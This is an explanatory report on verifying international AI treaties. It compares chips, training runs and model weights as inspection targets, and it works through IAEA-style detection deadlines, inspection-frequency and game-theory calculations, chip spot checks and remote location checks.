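# Lasting objects, passing events and copyable files as targets of AI treaty verification

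## Background: objects that last, events that end and files that can be copied

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement do what they promised. An international agreement to limit AI development would need it because few governments will hold back on a technology they think decisive while a rival might be carrying on in secret. AI developers buy thousands of specialized processors and run them for weeks or months to train a model, which is a large file of numbers that anyone who holds it can copy. An agreement could limit the processors, the training or the file, and each presents inspectors with a different problem. The processors will probably still be in the building next year. The training will have stopped by then, perhaps without leaving anything an inspector could find. The file may be only in that building or also in twenty others, and an inspector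 can't tell which by looking at it.

### How states check an agreement

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow the agreed rules. The verifier is the state or body that does the checking. The operator is the party being checked, which owns or runs the chips and may want to hide something. In a treaty between two rivals, each government checks the other's compliance and answers for the operators in its own country.

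Much of a verifier's knowledge begins with a declaration, in which the operator reports what it has, where it keeps it and what it does with it. Inspectors check the declaration on site. They arrive on a set date or at short notice, count things, read records, and may leave cameras or seals. Remote observation requires no invitation from the operator, and it includes satellites that photograph buildings and power lines, seismometers that register explosions, and intelligence services that intercept messages and recruit insiders.

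Visits to declared sites are not enough, because a careful violator would do the forbidden work somewhere else. Baker and colleagues therefore split verification into two tasks. The first, which resembles an audit, is to establish that the declared uses of computing power are what the operator claims and comply with the rules. The second is to establish that there are no undeclared uses. This means accounting for all the work done in known data centers and showing that nobody has a hidden data center, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used for a violation. The second task includes a search for undeclared sites, meaning facilities the operator has not reported. If the search finds none, how much reassurance that gives depends on how thorough the search was.

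Verifiers can miss violations or raise false alarms over innocent activity. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer violations but produces more false alarms, and someone has to investigate each alarm. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, each government chose its number based on how much doubt it would accept, given that inspectors sent to look at a tremor could also spy, and not on the science. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

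An inspector also learns something when an operator refuses access. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can treat refusal as a procedural violation, and the verifier can presume that it conceals a substantive one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Verification can also let honest parties demonstrate that they comply. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, calls this building confidence and lists it alongside detecting and deterring violations. Verifying compliance does not guarantee that the rule is a good one. A verifier might prove that a model took fewer than a set number of operations to train, and the model could still be dangerous.

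At the end of 2026, the leading AI powers have no agreement that would apply any of these methods to chips, training or weights. The United States and China agreed in September on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, and in November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to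 TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* that Washington would press G20 members not to establish AI oversight bodies. Britain, which presides over the G20 in 2027, wants that year's summit to produce a compact on AI, with independent verification of development among its principles, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In the fuller description in IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, independent experts would assess how companies manage risks, which differs from one state checking another. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, with representatives from 170 countries, and will hold a second in New York in 2027,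 as Donmez reported in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (2026).

### From chips to a finished model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the best of its day. Making one starts with AI chips, which are processors specialized for the arithmetic used in such models. One company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The operator installs thousands of chips in a data center, a building with a large power supply, cooling, and fast network links between the chips.

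Before training, a model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. During a training run, chips put pieces of text or other data through the function, compare its output with the correct one, calculate what small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and make those changes. They repeat this with new batches of data for weeks or months. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so each chip handles part of the work and they have to exchange results constantly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2024 paper on verification lists this heavy traffic between chips among the features that make large-scale training stand out. Developers save the weights at intervals so that they don't lose the whole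 run if something breaks down.

A later phase of training usually consists of reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. When the developers are satisfied, they stop training and keep the weights. The weights and a comparatively short program that runs them make up the usable model. The operator copies the weights onto other chips, often in other data centers, to answer users' requests. Running a trained model this way is called inference, and most chips used for inference can also be used for training.

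Proposals for limits often use two units, FLOP and H100-equivalents. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. H100-equivalents express the computing power of a mix of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, AI chips released in 2022. A newer chip that is three times as fast counts as three H100-equivalents. The conversion is partly a convention, because chips also differ in memory, in the speed of their links and in the number formats they handle well. A chip that equals three H100s for training may equal more or fewer for inference.

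A rough calculation connects the two. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a large run might get 40% of that in practice. Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" for thousands of chips over multiple months, so take 5,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, and one set at 10²⁵ FLOP would cover the operator in this example. An operator with 50,000 H100s would match the whole run in nine days and cross that threshold after about six. H100-equivalents measure the size of an operator's chip stock, and FLOP measure the computation it has done with those chips, so a small stock used for a long time can reach the same FLOP total as a large one used for a short time. The UN Scientific Advisory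 Board estimates that training computation has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade, so a leading developer needs less and less time to do the same amount of computing.

### Four tests for a target

Whether a verifier can usefully count something, or has to be watching at the right moment, depends on a few physical facts about it. This section describes those facts for an AI chip, a training run and a set of model weights.

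| | AI chip | Training run | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does it exist? | Years | Days to months | As long as anybody keeps a copy |
| Is it in one place at a time? | Yes | It occupies particular chips, sometimes in several buildings | No, copies can be anywhere |
| What does a duplicate cost? | The price of another chip | The computing time of the first run, over again | Almost nothing |
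| What does it leave behind? | The hardware itself, working or as scrap | Weights, plus any records someone kept | After copying, an unchanged original; after deletion, no sign of whether other copies exist |

Chips are a persistent stock of physical objects. They last for years, each is in one place at a time, and an inspector can count them. A training run is a transient event, and once it ends, a later visitor may find no trace of it. Weights are a copyable file, which its holder can duplicate at almost no cost without changing the original. The UN Scientific Advisory Board relies on much the same contrast when it recommends focusing verification on computing power. Large clusters of chips can be detected and measured, and a government can restrict who gets them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to share.

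Chips are both lasting and countable, but model weights are only lasting. A file on a well-kept disk does not wear out, and it will outlive every chip used to train it as long as someone renews the disk, but there is no way to count its copies. A count of chips is informative because the 10,000 chips an inspector sees in one hall cannot be in another hall at the same time, and because the operator can only get 10,000 more by buying or making them. Neither is true of weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. An inspector who finds one copy cannot tell whether there are others, and watching the operator wipe that drive shows only that the drive is empty.

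Training runs are scarce even though they do not last. A run is over in months, but it ties up chips that cannot do other work in the meantime, and repeating it from scratch takes about as much computing as doing it the first time. A target's lifetime mostly determines how long a verifier has to notice a violation, and the difficulty of duplicating it determines whether a verifier who has established a total can infer much about what else the operator might have.

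### Hard cases

When an operator switches off a data center, the computing stops but the chips remain. They are, if anything, easier to count, since inspectors can open servers without disrupting customers. All of the chips still count toward a cap on chips. Under a cap on training, the data center poses no problem while it is off, but the operator could turn the power back on a month later without buying anything. An idle data center is harder to identify remotely than through on-site inspection because it draws little power and gives off little heat, and in satellite images it might look like a warehouse.

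A fleet of chips that serves users day and night is permanent in the sense that an inspector could arrive on any day of the year and find it at work. But that work consists of requests that each take seconds or minutes, so the fleet is best thought of as a persistent stock with a stream of short events passing through it. A verifier usually needs to know whether part of the fleet was training something in March, rather than whether the service exists, and seeing it answer questions in June doesn't help with that. MIRI raises the same difficulty about a ban on large training runs, under which other states would need some way to check an operator's claim that its chips only do inference. For any steady activity, it is useful to ask whether the operator could suspend it for the length of a visit. An operator could pause a secret training run for three days without people noticing, but couldn't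 do the same with a public service that has millions of users.

Reinforcement learning that continues after a model's release is harder to divide into separate runs. The chips spend much of their time having the model attempt tasks, which is the same computation as serving users, and they update the weights in between. An operator could collect attempts from the released model all day and update it every night, indefinitely. Each update is a transient event and each new version of the weights is a new copyable file, so the definitions still apply, but they do not specify where one run ends and the next begins. The agreement would have to define this boundary, because a per-run threshold would do little if the operator could decide when a run ends. The agreement could count FLOP over the model's whole life, over a calendar year, or between one release and the next, and these rules give very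 different totals for the same behaviour.

A paused training run is partly an event and partly a file. Suppose the operator stops halfway, saves the half-trained weights and the training program's working state to a disk, and gives the chips back to other users. An inspector who comes during the pause will correctly find no training in progress. But the file preserves all the progress, and the operator can resume from it weeks later in another building, or hand it to another company that does. Two stretches of training, each below a compute threshold, can therefore produce a model whose total training compute exceeds it. In principle, the remedy is to count the first stretch's FLOP toward the second, so that the account follows the weights rather than the building. The verifier would then need to know where the starting weights came from, and a file carries no reliable record of its own history.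 The essay in War on the Rocks treats a secret cluster as a problem of detection, and a run spread over several firms or countries as one of accounting and attribution, since every piece may be in plain view but the verifier still has to add them up.

An algorithmic idea, such as a training method that gets the same result from half the computation, fits the category of copyable files only loosely, because it may not exist as a file at all. One researcher can explain it to another, and nobody can delete it from a person's memory. Two laboratories may also arrive at it independently, which leaves no chain of copies to trace. Algorithmic ideas are therefore a hopeless target for inspection, but they affect the other targets. With a more efficient algorithm, a run that stays within its FLOP limit can produce a model the limit was supposed to rule out, and a stock of chips that seemed safely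 small no longer is. MIRI accepts that states would have to revise what counts as AI hardware as algorithms improve.

### Vaynman and Volpe's two properties

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe instead sort technologies by how distinguishable their military uses are from their civilian ones, and by how far they are integrated into civilian life. If the uses are hard to distinguish, an inspector has to look closely to tell them apart. If the technology is also highly integrated, that close look exposes much that is unrelated to the inspection. The example in War on the Rocks compares missiles in fixed silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, stays put and has few plausible civilian uses. A fermenter may be producing beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, in a plant full of valuable commercial processes.

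The essay puts frontier computing uneasily between them. A training cluster is a physical installation that needs power and cooling and depends on a concentrated supply chain, so it is easier to find than a fermenter. But the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. To tell whether a declared run stayed under its threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. From the answers, it could also learn how fast a country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organizes its work. The same logic applies to AI even though the distinction that matters may be between permitted and forbidden uses rather than civilian and military ones. A limit on training, for example, would require inspectors to tell large training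 runs from inference, and both can be civilian.

Vaynman and Volpe's properties explain a problem that the four tests miss. A fermenter passes all four as a persistent stock, because it lasts, it is in one place, another one costs money and an inspector can count it. Yet the number of fermenters in a country is almost no help in judging whether it is making weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no standing international verification regime. The essay also attributes this to ordinary politics, including quarrels over commercial confidentiality and export controls, but the nature of the equipment made those quarrels harder to resolve. Counting objects helps verification only to the extent that their number limits what people can do with them, and only if those people let inspectors in.

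Neither property, however, has anything to do with time. A cluster and the training run inside it have the same civilian surroundings, and an inspector might learn the same secrets while checking either one. An inspector who arrives in June can count the chips that the operator installed in January, but a run that finished in May may have left nothing behind. Even if any expert would have recognised the run at once, no expert was there to see it. Similarly, a set of weights with a purely military purpose would be as distinguishable as a missile in its silo, but a verifier still could not say how many copies there were.

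AI chips last, so an inspector can find them months after they arrive. But legal and illegal uses are hard to distinguish from the chips alone, because finding them shows what the operator could do and little about what it did. A training run is closer to what many proposed agreements would forbid, but inspectors have a much shorter time to examine it.

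## How the lifetime of a target sets the time to detect a violation

Suppose an operator secretly starts a forbidden training run that will take 30 days. If inspectors discover the run on day 10, the other governments can insist that the operator stop, leaving it with a partly trained model. If they discover it on day 40, the finished model exists. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes checking rules on training by monitoring chips, and notes that once a run is over, its owner can copy the weights undetectably. So nobody can reverse the run, but on day 40 the other governments can still respond before the model has had much effect. They might suspend their own obligations, cut off chip supplies or press the operator not to use the model. By day 300, the operator may have been using the model for most of a year, and a response can punish the violation but not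 make up for it.

The detection window is the period in which a check would reveal the violation and the verifier could still act on the finding. Let d be the number of days for which an inspector could see evidence, D the number of days until action becomes pointless, and r the number of days the verifier needs to confirm the finding and act. Then:

window = the smaller of d and D − r

For a training run that leaves no records, d is the length of the run. If the verifier aims to stop the run, D is also the length of the run, so a verifier that needs a week to act has 23 days to detect a 30-day run. If the verifier only wants to respond in time, D is much longer and the window is the full 30 days. Chips in a hidden building can have a window of years. Weights last even longer than chips, but their window may be very short, because D ends as soon as the operator has put a copy somewhere the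 verifier can't reach.

### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programs to check that states are not taking material from them for weapons. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) describes the agency's core purpose as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. The agency defines both "significant" and "timely" numerically.

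A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. In the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA kept the values at 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These values allow for losses in manufacturing, so they differ from the critical mass.

To decide how quickly it has to notice that a significant quantity is missing, the agency estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The estimate assumes a well-prepared violator. The necessary plants already exist, the state has tested its processes with dummy components, and the non-nuclear parts of the weapon are ready. In the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA says that the time to detection should correspond approximately to the conversion time,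 and it lists the resulting goals:

| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Their oxides and other pure compounds, fresh fuel containing plutonium | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

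The times differ because some materials need more processing than others before they can be used in a weapon. Metal needs little more than shaping. With irradiated fuel, the state must first separate the plutonium from the fission products. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment, and thorium must be irradiated in a reactor before it yields anything usable.

The detection goals are at the long end of each range of conversion times, and the goal for metal is well beyond it. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish making weapon components about three weeks before the next one. It would still need to transport and assemble them, which the conversion time leaves out, but inspectors would by then be hoping to respond rather than to prevent. The agency also accepts longer goals for a state that it has concluded has no undeclared materials or activities.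 Its usual deadlines assume that the state may have a hidden conversion plant, so they can be looser when that seems unlikely.

Much of this applies to an agreement on AI. A compute threshold corresponds to the significant quantity, and the length of a training run corresponds to the conversion time. A cautious verifier would also assume that the operator has already debugged its training program, prepared its data and completed its small trial runs.

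The inspection interval for nuclear material does not carry over to AI training runs. Plutonium that a state removes on the 2nd of the month is still missing on the 30th, so an inspector who weighs the stock once a month will find every large diversion, though late. A 20-day training run between two monthly visits leaves every chip in place, so counting chips on the 30th would not reveal it. The IAEA can therefore space its visits about as far apart as the conversion time. A verifier looking for training runs would have to arrive during the run, unless the run left records that outlast it.

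Panda and his co-author James McKeon also warn that people who borrow from nuclear verification for AI tend to conflate two different jobs. The IAEA verifies that a state's civilian nuclear program really is civilian. Arms-control treaties let states check each other under whatever protocol they have negotiated. The method for setting a deadline is useful for both jobs, but two rivals negotiating over AI would have to agree on access from scratch.

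### How often inspectors would have to come

Inspections on a schedule the operator knows won't catch a run shorter than the gap between visits, because the operator can time the run to fall within that gap. If inspectors come on the first day of every quarter, the operator has 91 clear days and can fit three 30-day runs into them.

Inspectors could instead come once in every period of T days, on a random date. If the operator has to pick its starting date blind, a visit has a chance of about d/T of falling within a run of d days, as long as d is shorter than T. One visit a quarter would catch a 30-day run about a third of the time. (A run that straddles the end of a quarter has a slightly better chance of escaping.)

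But the operator notices when inspectors are in its building, and once they leave, it knows that nobody will return before the quarter ends. In two quarters out of three, at least 30 days remain after the visit, and the chance of at least one such quarter in a year is about 99%. An operator willing to wait for such a quarter can then train with no risk.

The remedy is to make a visit equally likely on every day, whatever has happened before. Inspectors could draw a number each morning and travel only if it comes up, so that a visit yesterday would make one today no less likely. Let λ be the average number of visits per day. Cut the run into n short slices. The chance of a visit in any one slice is about λd/n, and the chance that all n slices pass without one is (1 − λd/n)ⁿ. As the slices get thinner this approaches e^(−λd), so the chance of at least one visit during the run is

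1 − e^(−λd)

With four visits a year, λ is 4/365, so for a 30-day run λd is 0.33 and the chance of catching the run is 28%. The IAEA treats a detection probability of 90% as "high" when it plans how much material to sample. Meeting that standard here would require λd to be 2.3, or 28 visits a year. A 3-day run would require 280 visits a year, which is nearly a permanent presence. In contrast, one visit a year has a 98% chance of finding something that stays in the building for four years.

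| What inspectors could see | For how long | Chance with 4 visits a year | Visits a year for 90% | Visits a year for 90%, if stopping it takes a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short run | 3 days | 3% | 280 | No number is enough |
| A month-long run | 30 days | 28% | 28 | 37 |
| Forbidden chips in a declared building | 4 years | Nearly 100% | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

The last column is for a verifier that wants to stop the violation and needs seven days to confirm the finding, consult its government and get the operator to switch off. That delay makes no visible difference for the chips. With four visits a year, it lowers the chance of catching the month-long run in time from 28% to 22%. The 3-day run could not be stopped even if an inspector were present when it began, because it would end before the seven days were up. Continuous monitoring would have the same problem, so an agreement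 meant to address very short runs would also have to settle beforehand who may halt one, and on what evidence.

Under the daily draw, the operator gains nothing by splitting its run, because ten bursts of three days add up to the same 30 days of exposure and the same 28% chance of a visit during a burst. But if inspectors must announce visits 24 hours ahead, the operator can pause the run until they leave, and no number of visits will catch it. Moving 100,000 chips out of a data center unnoticed would be hard to do in 24 hours.

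The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every forbidden run they see. If they recognize only half, they need 56 visits a year instead of 28 for a 90% chance of detection. More visits also bring more false alarms. The IAEA usually sets the false-alarm probability for its material accounts at 5% or less. At 5% per visit, a site visited four times a year would average one false alarm every five years. With 28 visits a year it would average about three every two years, and with 280 it would average 14 a year. Someone would have to investigate each alarm while a rival government waited for the answer.

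A 28% chance of catching a violation can still be useful, because it may be enough to deter one. If an operator expects to gain G from a run nobody notices and to lose L if inspectors catch it, it loses on average when the probability of being caught exceeds G/(G + L). At 28%, this holds if L is more than about 2.6 times G. If the operator needs three such runs to reach its goal, inspectors have a 63% chance of catching at least one. But if a government believes that a run could give it a decisive advantage, it is hard to think of a penalty 2.6 times as large, so deterrence at these odds probably works best against violations of moderate value.

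### What game theory says about the timing of visits

Mathematicians have studied how an inspector should time a small number of visits when the operator deliberately chooses when to start a violation. Diamond's *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (1982) treats the case in which the operator can't see the inspections. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) sets out his solution for a period with a thorough check at the start and another at the end, and a fixed number of lighter visits in between. In this model, a violation continues until the next visit, which is certain to reveal it. The operator tries to make the delay before detection as long as possible, while the inspector tries to shorten it as much as possible.

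If the inspector can make one visit a year in addition to the year-end check, the best policy is to pick a random date between January 1 and about August 19, with later dates more likely than earlier ones. A visit after that would do little to deter the operator, who has no reason to start a violation in the autumn because the year-end check would soon find it. The operator's best reply is to start on January 1 with a probability of 37%, and otherwise at a random time before the same August date. The violation then goes unnoticed for an average of 0.37 years, or 134 days. Two visits reduce this to 78 days, and three to 55. For a large number k of visits, the average delay is close to the length of the period divided by 2k + 2/3.

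Avenhaus and Krieger associate visits that the operator can't see with instruments and remote surveillance. The operator does see inspectors who come in person, so it can wait for each visit to end and start a violation immediately afterward. The inspector should then space the visits evenly, so that every gap is equally long and no starting moment is better than another. The average delay before detection is the length of the period divided by k + 1, where k is the number of visits. Over a year, this is 183 days with one visit, 122 with two and 91 with three. Making the dates unpredictable doesn't shorten the delay. For the game with a single visit, Avenhaus and Krieger note that the inspector could randomize around the best date but would gain nothing by it.

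Avenhaus and Canty (2005), in *Playing for time*, studied a version of the game in which both sides decide as they go along and inspectors can make mistakes. If there are no false alarms but the year's single visit misses half of all violations, the average delay rises from six months to eight under Avenhaus and Krieger's solution, and the best date for the visit moves from the end of June to the end of April. The operator may also choose to comply. If visits are reliable, it complies when the penalty outweighs the gain from six months of violation with one visit a year, or from four months with two.

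These results suit violations that stay in place and benefit the violator a little more each day, such as a hidden cluster of chips serving a weapons laboratory, but they are a poor guide to catching training runs. Evenly spaced visits are the best policy against the hidden cluster when the operator can see inspectors coming. With visits 91 days apart, the same policy never catches a 30-day training run, because the operator can fit the run between visits.

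Avenhaus and Krieger treat this situation separately, in games with a critical time. They divide the calendar into periods, and an inspection can detect a violation only if it comes at the end of the period in which the violation began. Both sides plan in advance. If there are no false alarms, an inspector with one visit for two periods should choose each period with probability one half. With two visits for three periods, it should visit each with probability two thirds. The inspector can't do better than cover all the periods equally if the operator picks the period for a violation at random, which is also the operator's best plan. Four visits spread in this way over twelve month-long periods would cover a third of them, about what d/T gives for one visit a quarter.

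This also depends on the operator having to commit itself in advance. Suppose an agreement allows four visits a year on random dates. After the fourth, the operator knows that no more will come until the new year. There is a 71% chance that at least 30 days of the year will remain, so in most years the operator could complete its month of training without any risk, and in the others it could decide not to try. Negotiators like annual quotas, and in 1963 they argued over whether to set one at three or seven inspections. For events that end, an agreement would do better to fix an average rate over many years and let the number in any one year vary, so that the operator can never be sure that the year's last visit has passed.

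### How long a training run lasts

The formulas above need a value for d, and for a run that has to reach a compute threshold it comes from a simple division:

length of run = threshold / (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

At 40% utilization, a chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second achieves 40% of that speed in practice. A run on 100,000 of these chips reaches a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With a million chips, it takes about three days.

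| Chips in the run | Days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Visits a year for a 90% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 29 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 290 |

To keep the same chance of detecting a violation, a verifier has to increase its visits in proportion to the number of chips. An operator that doubles its fleet halves the detection window, so the verifier has to double its visits.

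Three days is much shorter than published descriptions of large runs. Shavit wrote in 2023 of hundreds or thousands of chips working for weeks or months, which is close to what Baker and colleagues call large-scale. These figures are consistent with the formula because the fleets are much smaller. The 5,000 chips from the earlier example would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The length of a run is also partly a choice. A developer that wants the best possible model has good reason to train for as long as its schedule allows. A violator that wants a particular model before anyone notices will use as many chips as it can to shorten the run. Inspectors may therefore have less time to find a violation than the months that today's runs take.

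A violator would probably need more than 3 days. Chips are harder to keep busy when they have to wait for each other's results, and if utilization fell to 20%, a million chips would need six days. Not every fleet has links fast enough to work on one model, and hardware failures would interrupt a run of this size. The model that other governments fear may also need ten times the computation set as the legal threshold, which would take the same million chips 29 days. Panda advises people who design AI verification to avoid planning for the worst case, and an agreement that had to guarantee the detection of every conceivable 3-day run might never be signed. Still, the IAEA bases its conversion times on fairly pessimistic assumptions about how well a state has prepared, and relaxes the deadlines only after it has evidence about that state. A verifier of AI agreements could also start with the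 short window and relax it only after it has such evidence.

### A lawful fleet and a forbidden run

The violator in these examples doesn't have to hide any chips. An operator could have a million chips for serving users, declare them all, let inspectors count them each spring for four years, and still use them in a forbidden run without changing the hardware. Shavit compares the chips to centrifuges, which can make uranium for reactors or, if run longer and in a different configuration, for bombs.

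The operator could complete a forbidden run without interrupting its service by using only part of its fleet. In a fleet of a million chips, 100,000 would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days while the other 900,000 kept answering requests, and users might notice slower replies or nothing at all. From its accurate count in the spring, the verifier could tell how quickly the operator could complete such a run, but not whether it had done so in August.

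Even so, the chip count determines how hard the rest of the job is, because it is the one term in the formula that inspectors can check by looking. If an agreement held an operator to about 8,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a year, and two or three unannounced visits would give a 90% chance of catching it. That limit would be very tight, since manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by the time Shavit wrote. It would also fail if the verifier had the wrong total. An operator with 8,000 chips in declared buildings and 92,000 somewhere else could finish the run in 29 days, while the verifier believed it had a year to catch it.

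## Counting chips and finding the buildings that hold them

A verifier can count declared chips mostly by using good records and a few hundred spot checks. Undeclared chips are much harder to count, because the verifier has to infer their existence from sales records, customs data, satellite images and informants.

### Spot checks on a declared stock

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a procedure that needs no new technology. Each government reports which data centers in its country hold AI chips, and keeps a register of who owns each chip and where it is. Inspectors visit the data centers and confirm that a random sample of the chips is there. The agreement can add cameras and perimeter controls if an operator might move chips and use them elsewhere between visits. Registering existing chips would be difficult, because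 there are millions of them and Scher and Thiergart know of no central system that tracks them. New chips are easier to register, because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced ones and inspectors could follow each chip from there.

For spot checks, the register must list every chip's serial number, model and rack position. The verifier draws the sample and should reveal it only when inspectors are on site, so that the operator can't make sure beforehand that those chips are in their racks. An inspector then opens the server and compares the serial number with the register. Anyone can print a label, so the inspector also needs evidence that is harder to fake. Some AI chips, including the H100, contain a private key, a secret number that lets the chip sign a message in a way others can check. The inspector could have the chip sign a random message, run a short program to confirm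 that the chip is as fast as its model should be, and look for damage to a tamper-evident seal. An empty casing or an old chip with a new label would fail these tests.

Let m be the share of declared chips that are missing and n the number that inspectors check. Each check has a probability of 1 − m of landing on a chip that is present, so the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 1,000 of 100,000 declared chips are gone, m is 1%, and 230 checks will find a gap with a probability of 90%.

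| Share missing | Out of 100,000 chips | Out of 10 million chips | Checks for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 22 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10,000 | about 2,300 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock. But a rival government will worry about the number missing rather than the share. Detecting that 10,000 chips are missing takes 22 checks if the operator declared 100,000, but about 2,300 if the register covers a country with 10 million. Inspectors can still manage that many by spreading them over the year.

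The formula assumes that inspectors never mistake a fake for a real chip. If the operator fills the gaps with fakes and half of them pass inspection, inspectors need 460 checks instead of 230. They will also find honest mistakes. If clerks have entered the wrong position for one chip in a thousand, a sample of 230 will contain at least one such error about a fifth of the time, even if nobody has taken a chip. The verifier could raise an alarm only when it finds at least two gaps, but this would cut the chance of catching a 1% loss from 90% to 67%, and getting back to 90% would take nearly 390 checks. It may be better to investigate every gap and give the operator a day or two to produce the chip.

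Chips also break. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a fleet of 100,000 would have about 47 interruptions a day. Technicians can fix many faults by cleaning or reconnecting a cable, but sometimes they have to replace a chip, and the register must then be updated. An operator that could write off chips without proof could report a thousand working chips as dead and run them somewhere else. It should therefore have to keep each failed chip until an inspector has confirmed its identity and watched its destruction. To move working chips, the operator could give notice, ship them under seal and let inspectors check them on arrival. A ban on moves during an inspection would prevent it from filling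 gaps at one site with chips from another.

A similar comparison has already raised questions about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, quotes press reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia AI chips. Nvidia cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove that Megaspeed smuggled any chips, but an inspector with a register could ask about those chips by serial number.

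### Checking location from a distance

A private key could also help to locate a chip without a visit. A server at a known location sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives over fiber after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. The operator can make the chip seem more distant by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. Repeating the test with servers in several cities narrows down the area. This gives only a rough location, which Scher and Thiergart consider an advantage because a government may not want to reveal exact sites.

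An operator could defeat this check by extracting the key from the chip and copying it to an ordinary computer in the declared region. That computer could then answer on time while the chip runs in another country. Scher and Thiergart think that today's chips are probably not secure against a state that possesses them. They estimate that new chips with better protection would take at least two years to develop, and manufacturers would then need more than a year to replace much of the existing stock.

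A faster option is to add a small secure processor to each existing chip and put both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years for development and another year for production and installation. Each government would have to be convinced that its rival had not built a secret way to extract the keys. Technicians would also need physical access to every chip, so the verifier would have to find the chips before it could monitor their location remotely.

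US law already restricts where companies may ship AI chips. The Commerce Department introduced export controls on advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In April 2025 it required licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it lifted that restriction in July. These controls apply to the movement of hardware. According to Epoch AI, as of April 2026 a Chinese company could generally rent the same chips in a data center abroad, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions-list checks. A treaty that limited a country's computing power would also need a rule for rented chips, and checking a chip's location can't show who is using it.

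### Chips that nobody declared

A sample drawn from the register can't include a chip that the operator never registered. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that hidden chips are the part of verification most likely to become unmanageable as agreements try to cover smaller amounts of computing. If inspectors track all new chips from the factory, they only have to search for chips that already existed when the agreement took effect. New supply is relatively easy to watch because inspectors can monitor the chip factories, the only three firms that make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

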